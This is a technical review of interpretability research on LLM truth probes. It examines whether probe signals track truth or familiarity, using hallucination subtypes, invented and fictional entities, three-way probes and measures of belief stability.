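$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac12\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The divergence is 0 if blocking doesn't change the predictions and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, if the two sets of predictions have no tokens in common. A wrong answer counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated if it is below.

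| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. The cut-off is quite strict, though, because about half of correct answers would fall below it if they are spread evenly around their average. Some "unassociated" errors may therefore depend on the subject as much as many correct answers do.

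The mix of errors changes sharply with popularity. These are LLaMA's results for the groups of subjects with the fewest and the most Wikipedia page views:

| Popularity | Correct | Associated | Unassociated | Associated share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

The model makes fewer errors about popular people, but a larger share of those errors come from learned links. Even in the most popular group, most errors do not come from such links.

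### What happens inside the model

The two kinds of error already differ in the first layer. Cheang and colleagues measured the average length, or norm, of the subject tokens' hidden states. In LLaMA, the norm for associated hallucinations was about 0.99 times the norm for correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, the ratio was about 0.96 in the first layer and fell further towards the middle layers.

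They trace this to how well the subject matches the model's weights. Part of each layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix, and the output is larger if $x$ lines up with the matrix's main directions. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, the overlap is

$$r(x) = \frac{\lVert x^\top V V^\top \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}.$$

The overlap was clearly lower for unassociated hallucinations than for associated ones in both models. Cheang and colleagues infer that training had given the models well-developed representations of the subjects in the associated cases. This resembles the signals that mark a name as known or unknown, which are also weak evidence of whether a particular answer is right.

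In the middle layers, the vector that attention carries from the subject to the last token is likewise about as large for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and much smaller for unassociated hallucinations. These results suggest that strong attention to the subject indicates recall, whether or not the recalled answer is right. An earlier method had treated it as a sign that the answer was factual.

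By the later layers, the last token's hidden state reflects how much information it has received about the subject. In early layers, the hidden states for different questions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point the same way). By layer 25 of LLaMA, the similarity has dropped to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations. When the token has received little information about the subject, its hidden state mostly reflects the wording that all the prompts share.

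Unassociated hallucinations form a separate cluster, while associated ones are mixed in with the correct answers. The silhouette coefficient measures how well two groups are separated on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that they overlap. It was 0.40 in LLaMA and 0.33 in Mistral between unassociated hallucinations and correct answers, but 0.002 and −0.001 between associated hallucinations and correct answers.

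A silhouette coefficient near 0 does not rule out a truth direction. The coefficient depends on distances across all the thousands of numbers in a hidden state, so it could miss a difference along a single direction, which is the kind of difference a probe is trained to detect.

### How well do the probes do?

Cheang and colleagues trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, tested it on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. They compared three internal signals with two simple scores, the probability of the answer and the subject's page views. The table gives AUROCs for separating errors from correct answers.

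| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

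Two of the Mistral rows are uncertain because a second table in the same paper gives different values: 0.89 and 0.59 for the subject's hidden state, and 0.81 and 0.57 for page views. The gap between the two kinds of error is large in both tables.

A subject's page views contain no information about what the model answered, but they predict LLaMA's unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the best probe does (AUROC 0.87 against 0.93). A subject's fame is therefore nearly enough to identify these errors, and most of the probe's success on them could come from detecting it. The comparison does not prove that the probe works this way, because two scores with similar AUROCs can still rank individual answers differently.

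Neither page views nor the probability of the answer helps detect associated hallucinations, so the last-token probe's score of 0.69 must come from something else in the hidden state. It could be a weak truth signal or a side effect of the sorting rule.

Every associated hallucination depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Suppose half the correct answers fall below that average, and the other half are distributed like the associated hallucinations. Each associated hallucination then outranks all of the lower half on dependence, and comparisons with the upper half are a toss-up. Treating stronger dependence as a sign of error would give an AUROC of

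$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.75.$$

A probe that detected this dependence perfectly would score above 0.69 without any information about truth. It is unclear how well a probe can detect it, since the attention probe reached only 0.58. Still, the 0.69 is not good evidence of a truth signal until someone rules this explanation out.

The weakness on associated hallucinations is hard to see in overall scores, because 84% of LLaMA's errors are unassociated. A probe that matched the last-token results on both kinds of error would have an overall AUROC of 0.89, and page views alone would get 0.81. A single probe may not achieve both results, though. When Cheang and colleagues trained on a mixture of the two kinds of error, the AUROC on LLaMA's unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

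A probe with an AUROC of 0.69 would also raise many false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 60% of LLaMA's associated hallucinations but flagged 32% of its correct answers. At those rates, it would flag about 845 associated hallucinations and 1,125 correct answers across the full set of questions. For unassociated hallucinations, the probe caught 87% and flagged only 7.5% of correct answers.

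Asking the same question several times does not solve the problem, because a model that has learned a strong but misleading link tends to repeat the same mistake. In both models, a score based on the consistency of five sampled answers had an AUROC of about 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones.

### Teaching the model to refuse

The same difference appears when researchers train a model to decline questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, keeping those answers, and 1,000 that had led to unassociated hallucinations, replacing those answers with refusals. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones.

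The model also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. This is almost the same as its refusal rate for associated hallucinations, so the training did not teach it to distinguish the two. We would expect this if the model had learned to refuse when a subject seemed unfamiliar.

Training on associated hallucinations instead helped little. The model then refused 33% of new questions that had led to associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues argue that the hidden states for associated hallucinations vary too much from subject to subject for the model to learn a common pattern. Another explanation is that the model did not know the right answers and so had no basis for recognizing its mistakes.

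### How much of the overlap is built in?

The sorting rule selects wrong answers that depend heavily on the subject, based on the effect of blocking the flow of information from the subject to the last token. As expected, then, associated hallucinations resemble correct answers in how much information flows between those two points. The clustering result follows almost as directly, because if the last token receives a lot of information about each person, its hidden state will vary from person to person.

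The similarities in attention and clustering follow partly from the definition, so they add little evidence that models fail to represent truth. Cheang and colleagues present these measurements as a more comprehensive view of how the model produces each kind of answer, which is a reasonable defence of them as a description.

Other results do not follow from the rule, because it uses neither page views nor the norms of the subject's hidden states. The share of associated errors rises from 1% to 29% with popularity, and the norms already differ in the first layer.

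The detection results are also some evidence against a strong, separate truth signal in the hidden state. Selecting errors by their dependence on the subject would not erase such a signal, and a probe trained on 2,000 labelled examples should have found it. The selection method therefore appears to explain much of the resemblance but not the probes' poor performance.

A controlled experiment supports this conclusion without using the sorting rule. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined the associated attribute with probability $\rho$; otherwise, the attribute was random. This imitates real patterns, such as the link between surnames ending in "-kov" and Russian birthplaces.

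They trained small models on descriptions of half these people and tested five ways of detecting hallucinations, including a linear probe. Some worked well when surnames carried no information, but performance fell sharply as $\rho$ rose to 0.9. The same happened when they continued training an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model. Stronger correlations also made refusal-trained models less likely to refuse questions about unknown people, and models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones. Nobody in this data is famous, so a learned association can make a detector fail even when the person is unfamiliar.

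Wang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in larger models, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They took each model's most common answer out of ten and measured how much the Wikipedia articles mentioning the things in the question overlapped with those mentioning the things in the answer:

$$J = \frac{|\text{articles}_{\text{question}} \cap \text{articles}_{\text{answer}}|}{|\text{articles}_{\text{question}} \cup \text{articles}_{\text{answer}}|}.$$

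For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, all the detectors, including the linear probe, got worse as the overlap rose. Most were barely better than chance in the fifth of cases with the highest overlap. This makes it less likely that the weak results for associated hallucinations are limited to two small models. However, overlap in Wikipedia is only a proxy for what a model has learned, and these questions differ in more than how strongly the question and answer are linked.

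Wang and colleagues also show mathematically why confidence is a poor guide in such cases. In their simplified model, each input has a label of +1 or −1. In one region the label is +1 in 99% of cases, in another it is −1 in 99%, and everywhere else it is random. The best prediction in the first region is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98.$$

They prove that, given enough data and some technical conditions, a method that fits every training example will still predict close to 0.98 for new inputs in that region, including the 1% that are exceptions. A detector that flags low confidence can catch guesses in the random region but will miss these exceptions. The proof concerns only the model's output, so it does not show that a probe of its hidden states must fail.

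### Do famous answers attract the model?

A model might also favor a wrong answer because the answer itself is famous, regardless of how it relates to the subject. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* tests this with multiple-choice questions. Only the wrong options change between versions of a question: they are random, all more popular than the right answer, or all less popular. The table shows accuracy on 874 questions that require combining several facts.

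| Model | Random wrong options | More popular | Less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong options did not reduce accuracy for these three small models, but they lowered it by 6.4 points for Claude and 7.4 points for Gemini. The study suggests that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have nothing to do with the question. For small models like those in most probing studies, whether a wrong answer is related to the subject may therefore matter more than how famous it is.

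Some of the study's other figures largely reflect its design. In the version with popular options, every wrong option is more popular than the right one. This largely explains the correlation of −0.89 between one model's accuracy and the popularity of the option it chose. It also largely explains why 99.8% of errors on questions the models could otherwise answer went to a more popular option.

Another test used only questions that five small models had answered correctly without any options. When given popular wrong options, the models got 52% of these questions right. Some of the failures must involve facts the models could recall, but the figure does not isolate the effect of popularity. That would require comparing results on the same questions with random wrong options. In the same study, about 29% of errors with popular options were on questions the same model got right with less popular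 ones, but guessing among four options would produce a rate of 25%.

### Does "recall, not truthfulness" follow?

Cheang and colleagues first posted their paper as *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* and concluded that models' internal states encode only patterns of knowledge recall, not truthfulness. In the version published in July 2026, they made the title a question and wrote in the subtitle that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, a weaker claim that fits the evidence better.

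One problem with the stronger claim is that the models may not have stored the right answers. A probe would then fail on these errors even if the model represented the truth of every fact it had stored. The sorting rule establishes that an answer relied on the subject, but doesn't test whether the model had stored the correct answer.

Other studies do make this check. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) isolate cases where the model encodes the right answer but gives a wrong one to the test prompt, with certainty above a threshold. If probes missed such errors about famous people, that would be much stronger evidence against a truth signal.

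A model can make many of its errors despite knowing the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions that required choosing between two scientists, then asked separately about the facts needed to decide. In 61% of one Claude configuration's errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. This share may not hold for associated hallucinations because the tasks are so different.

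The probe's position is a second problem. Cheang and colleagues' last-token probe reads the last layer at the end of the prompt, before the model has written its answer. In other work, error detection has worked best at the answer tokens, and Azaria and Mitchell's probe for LLaMA2-7b worked best at layer 16 of 32. A probe at the answer tokens or in a middle layer might separate associated hallucinations from correct answers more clearly.

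The trivia test by Servedio and colleagues avoids some of these problems. Its probes took whole sentences as input and covered several layers. Each question had both right and wrong answers, so the subject's fame could not help a probe tell them apart. At LLaMA2-7b's best layer, accuracy averaged 59% and ranged from 54% to 65% across the 14 quiz websites that supplied the questions. Adjusting the cut-off did not raise accuracy, and questions from two other datasets gave similar results.

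These figures are close to those for associated hallucinations, where the last-token probe's detection rates at a cut-off of 0.5 correspond to 64% accuracy on equal numbers of hallucinations and correct answers. However, the two tests cover different kinds of error. Servedio and colleagues kept questions on which the model was uncertain, while associated hallucinations tend to be answers to which the model assigns a high probability.

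### Can probes detect confident errors?

Confident errors become more important as models learn to decline questions they are unsure about. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that the remaining errors are then mostly confident, so methods based on the model's expressed uncertainty can detect few of them.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Using 22,267 questions, they compared five models before and after the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. The chat versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base versions. These errors were most common for subjects of middling to low popularity, so a confident error is not necessarily about a famous subject.

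They also checked how highly each model ranked the first token of the right answer when it was confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, which has more questions about well-known subjects, the median rank was 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen3-8B. On PopQA, which has more obscure subjects, the median ranks were 42 and 16. The models may therefore have retained some information about the right answer more often when the subject was well known, which would give a truth probe something to detect.

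Mistral's vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, so even the token ranked 42nd is in the top 0.2%. But a right answer could rank highly just because it begins with a common first name. Without the ranks of other plausible wrong answers for comparison, we cannot tell how much a high rank reflects knowledge of the fact.

Huang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that probes can detect confident errors. They trained linear probes on 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident wrong ones from versions of Mistral-7B. Probes on the middle and late layers had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.82. On a similar test, the answer's probability scored 0.66 and agreement between repeated answers scored 0.54.

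The paper's main text cites these probes as evidence that hidden states do not secretly retain the right answer, and its appendix cites them as evidence that truth remains linearly separable. The probes test only whether an answer is right or wrong. A hidden state could contain a signal that an answer is doubtful without containing the correct one, so the results do not support the main text's claim.

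Familiarity could also explain part of these scores. Confident errors were more common for less popular subjects, so a probe could use popularity to separate them from confident right answers. Even the source of the question is informative. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, 72% of confident errors came from PopQA, compared with 50% of confident right answers. A score based only on the dataset would have an AUROC of

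$$\tfrac12(1 + 0.72 - 0.50) = 0.61$$

if the probing sample had the same mix. The 0.75 to 0.82 is well above this, but a fair test of truth would also have to match the popularity of the subjects.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) finds a similar advantage for probes in a setting where fame should matter much less. The models answered questions about financial reports, and the paper counts an answer as confident if eight further samples all agree. A linear probe detected errors among these confident answers with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single score based on the model's output. The probe's advantage was largest for errors such as applying the wrong operation to the right numbers.

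So hidden states can contain information about confident errors that the model's output does not reveal. But a probe that read the hidden state before the model answered recovered most of the advantage, and including the answer added at most 0.04. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how likely the model is to get a question wrong, rather than whether a particular answer is false. Moving the probe between two sets of financial questions also reduced its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, which suggests that part of what it learned was specific to the task.

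## What do probes make of invented entities?

"The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" names a city and a country that do not exist, but a two-way truth probe still classifies it as true or false.

A probe's verdict of "true" or "false" on a claim about invented entities is hard to interpret, because a model that has never seen the names has no basis for accepting either the claim or its negation. A "false" verdict could mean that the probe detected unfamiliar names or that it found no support for the claim. A "true" verdict could come from the sentence's ordinary form or a badly placed cut-off. A score near 0.5 is also ambiguous, since, as *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* points out, it may reflect the model's uncertainty or just a weak probe.

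One possible fix is to let a two-way probe abstain. The same study did this with conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of labelled statements to determine which scores are reliable. Each new statement then gets a set of labels that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. If the set is empty or contains both labels, the statement counts as neither true nor false.

With a difference-of-means probe on the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, only 7% of invented statements about word meanings fell in the gap between the two confident regions, labeled "neither". A probe that detected only truth should have put most invented statements there. The 90% guarantee does not apply to them, because it covers only statements like those used for calibration, which were all true or false.

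### How to invent a city

The names in that study come from a program that imitates the spelling of real names. It cuts each real name into short overlapping pieces, so that "ability" becomes "ab", "bi", "il" and so on, and counts how often each piece follows another:

$$T(j \mid i) = \frac{\text{count}(i \to j)}{\sum_x \text{count}(i \to x)}.$$

The program makes a new name by starting with a common opening and adding pieces according to these probabilities until it reaches an ending. "Norminsk" looks like a city name because its letters follow one another as they do in real ones.

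Many names made this way already belong to real things. The researchers looked up place names in the gazetteer GeoNames, ran drug names through software that recognizes chemicals, and compared disease names with their own list. They then searched the web and dropped any name within a letter or two of a real one.

| Kind of name | Generated | Left after the first check | Left after the web search |
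|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 500 | 310 | 219 |
| Countries | 250 | 238 | 138 |
| Drugs | 500 | 315 | 243 |
| Diseases | 200 | 181 | 131 |

They checked made-up dictionary words only against word lists.

These checks make exposure unlikely but cannot rule it out. A web search does not cover everything in a model's training text, and a search for one kind of entity can miss similar names for another. "Jamoates" passed a search for countries, but jamoats are local districts in Tajikistan. Invented names are also split into tokens that appear many times in the training text, and the ending of "Norminsk" may suggest Russia or Belarus. The datasets are now public, so future models may be trained on text about Norminsk. That problem does not affect the models discussed here, the latest of which date from March 2025.

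### Invented statements in the "not true" class

An experimenter might train a probe to separate true statements from everything else, so that it rejects invented statements. Dies and colleagues use this labelling as the baseline in P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), their framework for testing how stable a model's truth judgments are. The "not true" class contains false, invented and fictional statements, plus some random vectors.

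This labelling makes familiarity predict the label. The city set has 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones, 2,712 about invented cities and 700 about fictional ones. Suppose a score is 0 for invented names and 1 for all others. Leaving out the random vectors, it accepts every true statement and 3,432 of the 6,144 others, a false-positive rate of 0.559. Its AUROC is

$$\tfrac12(1 + 1 - 0.559) = 0.72.$$

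The same score has an AUROC of 0.5 if the set contains only true and false statements about real cities.

A linear probe can also combine truth and familiarity. Suppose true statements lie around +1 on a truth direction, false ones around −1, and invented ones around 0. A probe that used only this direction would need a cut-off well above 0 to reject the invented statements, and it would then also reject true statements with a weak truth signal. Giving some weight to familiarity separates invented statements from true ones with fewer of these errors, so the probe learns to use it in training. But the same weight lowers the scores of true statements about obscure places.

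### A three-way probe

The obvious way to handle statements about invented entities is to give them their own class. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* classifies a statement $\phi$ by how strongly the model's knowledge $K$ supports it. The statement is true for the model if $P(\phi \mid K)$ reaches a threshold, false if $P(\neg\phi \mid K)$ does, and "neither" if neither probability reaches its threshold.

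The study's probe, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), reads every token of the statement instead of only the last one. Multiple-instance learning handles data in which labels apply to groups of items. Here, each group, or "bag", contains the hidden states of one statement's tokens, and the experimenter knows the statement's label but not which tokens carry the signal.

Training a classifier for one class takes three steps:

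1. A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, learns to separate the bags in that class from the rest.
2. The method scores every token in the positive bags. A token counts as positive only if its score is in the top share, set by a parameter $\eta$, and it belongs to the part that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" qualifies. All other tokens count as negative.
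3. A new support vector machine learns from the individual tokens with these labels.

This produces separate classifiers for true, false and neither. If their scores are $g_k$, the method converts them into probabilities with fitted constants $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z_k = \alpha_k g_k + \beta_k.$$

The reply only partly succeeds, because the classifier for "true" still has both false and invented statements as negative examples. Familiarity can help it as before, even though the final output has three classes.

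Across sixteen models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, sAwMIL did better than both the two-way probes and asking the models directly. On word meanings, where the difference-of-means probe had failed, it classified almost all of the invented statements correctly for Qwen2.5-14B. It also transferred between cities, medicines and word meanings.

How much of this success concerns truth? The study measures performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. If $s$ is the number of statements, $c$ the number classified correctly, $t_k$ the number in class $k$ and $p_k$ the number assigned to it,

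$$\text{MCC} = \frac{cs - \sum_k p_k t_k}{\sqrt{\left(s^2 - \sum_k p_k^2\right)\left(s^2 - \sum_k t_k^2\right)}}.$$

The word set has 2,520 true, 2,480 false and 3,500 invented statements. A classifier that recognizes every invented name but guesses at random between true and false would get about 6,000 of the 8,500 right. Its MCC would be 0.55, even though it cannot tell true statements from false ones. The next table compares this baseline with sAwMIL's average results on a domain it was not trained on.

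| Tested on | Recognizes invented names and guesses the rest | sAwMIL trained on another domain |
|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 0.55 | 0.63 (cities), 0.70 (medicines) |
| Cities | 0.42 | 0.82 (medicines), 0.90 (word meanings) |
| Medicines | 0.30 | 0.62 (cities), 0.72 (word meanings) |

The baseline assumes that the test statements have the same mix as the full sets, and the sAwMIL figures are somewhat inflated because they use each model's best layer. Even so, sAwMIL scores far above the baseline on cities and medicines, so it must be detecting more than unfamiliar names there. The evidence is weaker for the probes trained on cities and tested on word meanings, because a probe could score 0.63 by recognizing every invented statement and classifying only 59% of the others correctly.

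### Fictional and invented statements

All the invented statements so far are unfamiliar and have no real-world truth value. Fictional statements also lack a real-world truth value, but they can be familiar. For example, a model has probably read about the city in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean," although the city isn't real.

Dies and colleagues collected fictional cities from books, films, comics and games, and fictional drugs and diseases from fan sites and a spoof medical guide. Their fictional words come from Roald Dahl's books and from Dothraki and Na'vi, the constructed languages of *Game of Thrones* and *Avatar*. They also made a second group of invented names that imitates the spelling of the fictional ones. This makes spelling a less likely explanation for any difference between the effects of fictional and invented statements.

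To check that the fictional statements were more familiar, they measured the probability a model gives to the object of each statement, such as the country or disease. If $O(s)$ is the set of object tokens in statement $s$,

$$\text{Fam}(s) = \frac{1}{|O(s)|} \sum_{t_i \in O(s)} p(t_i \mid t_{<i}).$$

These are the averages for the base version of Qwen2.5-14B:

| Domain | True | False | Fictional | Invented |
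|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.223 | 0.216 | 0.170 | 0.019 |
| Medicines | 0.375 | 0.366 | 0.062 | 0.036 |
| Word meanings | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

The order is much the same in the other twenty models. True and false statements have similar values partly because about half of each group contains "not", so the right country appears in both true affirmative statements and false negated ones.

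The values for fictional cities are harder to interpret because the objects in those statements are often real places, such as the Pacific Ocean or Rhode Island. That may be why fictional cities score much closer to real cities than fictional medicines do to real medicines. In the chat version of Gemma-7B, objects are even more probable in fictional city statements than in true ones (0.159 against 0.141). For cities, the measure therefore does not show that the fictional names are familiar to the models.

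### Relabelling statements as true

P-StaT tests what happens to true statements when the experimenter treats some fictional or invented ones as true. Let $B_0$ be the true statements that a probe or model accepts at baseline, and $B$ the true statements it accepts after the change. The retraction rate is the share of accepted statements that it no longer accepts:

$$\rho_R = \frac{|B_0 \setminus B|}{|B_0|}.$$

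If a probe accepts 1,000 true statements at baseline and rejects 30 of them afterwards, the rate is 0.03.

For the probe version, Dies and colleagues moved one group of statements into the "true" class and retrained sAwMIL. Retraction rates were almost always below 0.10. Pooling their counts over all 21 models gives these rates:

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
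| Invented, spelled like real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| All fictional statements | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Fictional statements that are true in the story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The probe results give little support to Dies and colleagues' conclusion that unfamiliar statements are generally more destabilizing than familiar ones. Invented statements caused more retractions than fictional ones for medicines, fewer for cities, and about the same number for word meanings. Random vectors, which have no meaning, caused about as many retractions as invented medicines did. Much of the effect may come from retraining on changed labels, whatever the relabelled statements are about.

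A difference-of-means probe was far less stable. Relabelling random vectors as true made it reject 40% of the true city statements it had accepted and 79% of those about word meanings. Moving any large group into the "true" class shifts that class's average, and this probe cannot compensate. Still, invented statements caused more retractions than fictional ones in all three domains.

The opposite change, from rejecting a statement to accepting it, is more informative about familiarity. At baseline, the sAwMIL probes rejected 1,622 true statements about medicines across all models. They accepted 52% of these after statements about invented drugs with names spelled like real ones moved into the "true" class, but only 23% after statements about drugs with names spelled like fictional ones did. Each group had 1,000 statements, so size cannot explain the difference. The baseline probe may have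 rejected true statements about some real drugs because their names resembled those of the invented drugs in its "not true" class, as we would expect if the labels rewarded it for detecting unfamiliar names. Dies and colleagues do not report which statements the probe later accepted, so we cannot check whether they were about obscure drugs.

### Why prompting gives much higher rates

For the prompted version, Dies and colleagues put 100 statements from one group before a question about a true statement. The model then chose between "true", "false" and "neither true nor false". The median retraction rates were much higher:

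| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| All fictional statements | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional statements that are true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Unfamiliar statements clearly have the larger effect, and the order was broadly the same with 20 or 50 statements. But the prompt has no instruction to treat the preceding statements as true. After a hundred statements about unknown places, a model might reasonably treat the next one as made up too and answer "neither", which counts as a retraction.

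The gap between the two versions also does not show that a model's internal judgments are stable while its answers are not. Retraining a probe does not change the test statements' hidden states or their "true" labels, whereas adding 100 sentences to the prompt can change the hidden states. A closer comparison would apply the unchanged baseline probe to the true statements after the same 100 sentences.

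### A graded measure of stability

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) ask how well a belief holds up alongside everything else a model does not reject. They first use a three-way sAwMIL probe to sort statements into beliefs, disbeliefs and suspended beliefs. The probe learns the suspended-belief class entirely from invented statements.

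Let $X$ be the set of beliefs and suspended beliefs. For a belief $P$ and another statement $x$ from $X$, a second probe reads the sentence "Given $x$, $P$", for example "Given the city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates, the city of Surat is located in India". Its probability for "true" serves as an estimate of $\Pr(P \mid x)$. The stability of $P$ is the share of these conditions under which the estimate stays above a threshold $t$:

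$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\left|\{x \in X \setminus \{P\} : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}\right|}{|X \setminus \{P\}|}.$$

The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the first probe classifies as beliefs. A belief that stays above that threshold under 900 of 1,000 conditions has a stability of 0.9.

Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median of the models' average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. The study then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user dispute each one three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. But the effects were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 on the probability scale, and the confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations.

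The same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, even after accounting for each belief's probability. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that something about the statements could cause this agreement. Exposure during training is an obvious candidate, because models trained on similar text tend to learn the same facts well. The study has no fictional statements, so it cannot separate unfamiliar conditions from conditions that merely lack a truth value.

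### Is "neither" more than "unfamiliar"?

The three-way probe learns "neither" only from invented names, and several findings suggest that it detects unfamiliar strings:

- In "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", the "neither" classifier can respond strongly at "Staakess", before the sentence has claimed anything. Training had labelled tokens in that part of the sentence as negative, so the response is not something the labels asked for.
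- It often works well in early layers. In the chat version of Gemma-7B, it could identify invented medicines well before layer 17, where the classifiers for true and false performed best. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* suggests that early layers may be sensitive to rare combinations of tokens.
- Llama-3-8B's probe placed statements about moniliasis, a real medical condition, close to the "neither" region.

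Spelling alone can also reveal many invented names, as it did in the Polish experiments.

A probe that detects unfamiliar names can still give the correct label. The study defines "neither" by what the model knows, not by what is true in the world, so "neither" is correct for a statement about moniliasis if the model knows nothing about it. Obscure real names therefore can't show whether a probe detects unfamiliar names or missing knowledge, since it would label them "neither" either way. The study recommends further checks on whether invented statements are good stand-ins for what a model does not know.

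Fictional names can separate the explanations, because a model may know them well although they refer to nothing real:

| Statement | If "neither" means unfamiliar | If "neither" means no real-world truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Norminsk is located in Jamoates | neither | neither |
| Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean | true or false | neither |
| Bikini Bottom is located in Rhode Island | true or false | neither |

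A test of how a probe treats invented entities must keep fictional statements out of the probe's training data, or the probe could learn their label. P-StaT's published results do not provide such a test, because its training data always includes fictional statements and its stability measures cover only true statements.

If the probe labeled the Pacific Ocean claim "true" and the Rhode Island claim "false", the result would need careful interpretation. The probe might be detecting a familiar pair. It might also be tracking truth within the story, since Ying and colleagues found truth probes that transfer between fact and fiction. Either way, its "neither" class would not cover familiar claims about things that do not exist.

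The comparison should also match the statements' objects. Statements about fictional cities often name real locations, while those about invented cities name invented countries, so a probe could separate the two groups without recognizing any fictional city. Pairing invented cities with real locations, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in the Pacific Ocean", would remove that difference.

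## Do probes recognize true facts that are rare?

There is no clear answer yet. No published study seems to have taken true facts that a model saw a known number of times in training, confirmed that the model knew them, and compared a truth probe's scores for the rare and common ones. The closest experiments either make the wording of a fact less familiar or teach models new facts.

### What makes the test fair

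A probe may give Brenda Johnston's real birthplace a low score because the model never learned it. A probe's failure on rare facts is therefore evidence of a familiarity confound only if the model has been shown to know those facts.

Suppose a probe classifies 95% of statements correctly when the model knows the relevant fact and 50% when it does not, however common the fact is. If the model knows 90% of the common facts and 40% of the rare ones, the probe's accuracy is

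$$\text{common: } 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.905, \qquad \text{rare: } 0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.68.$$

The probe does 22.5 points worse on rare facts, although familiarity has no effect on it.

In the next table, a fact is common if its subject and object often occur together in the training text, and rare if they seldom do.

| True fact | Probe detecting truth | Probe detecting familiarity | What the score can show |
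|---|---|---|---|
| Common and known | high | high | nothing, because both explanations predict it |
| Common but unknown | no reliable signal | high | consistently high scores suggest familiarity |
| Rare but known | high | low | which of the two explanations is right |
| Rare and unknown | no reliable signal | low | little, because a low score may only reflect missing knowledge |

A model can fail to learn a fact even if the two entities in it often appear together in the training data. Sports reports, for example, might often mention a footballer and a coach together but hardly ever mention that they are cousins. A model can also learn rare facts. OLMo-7B could name the constellation for most stars.

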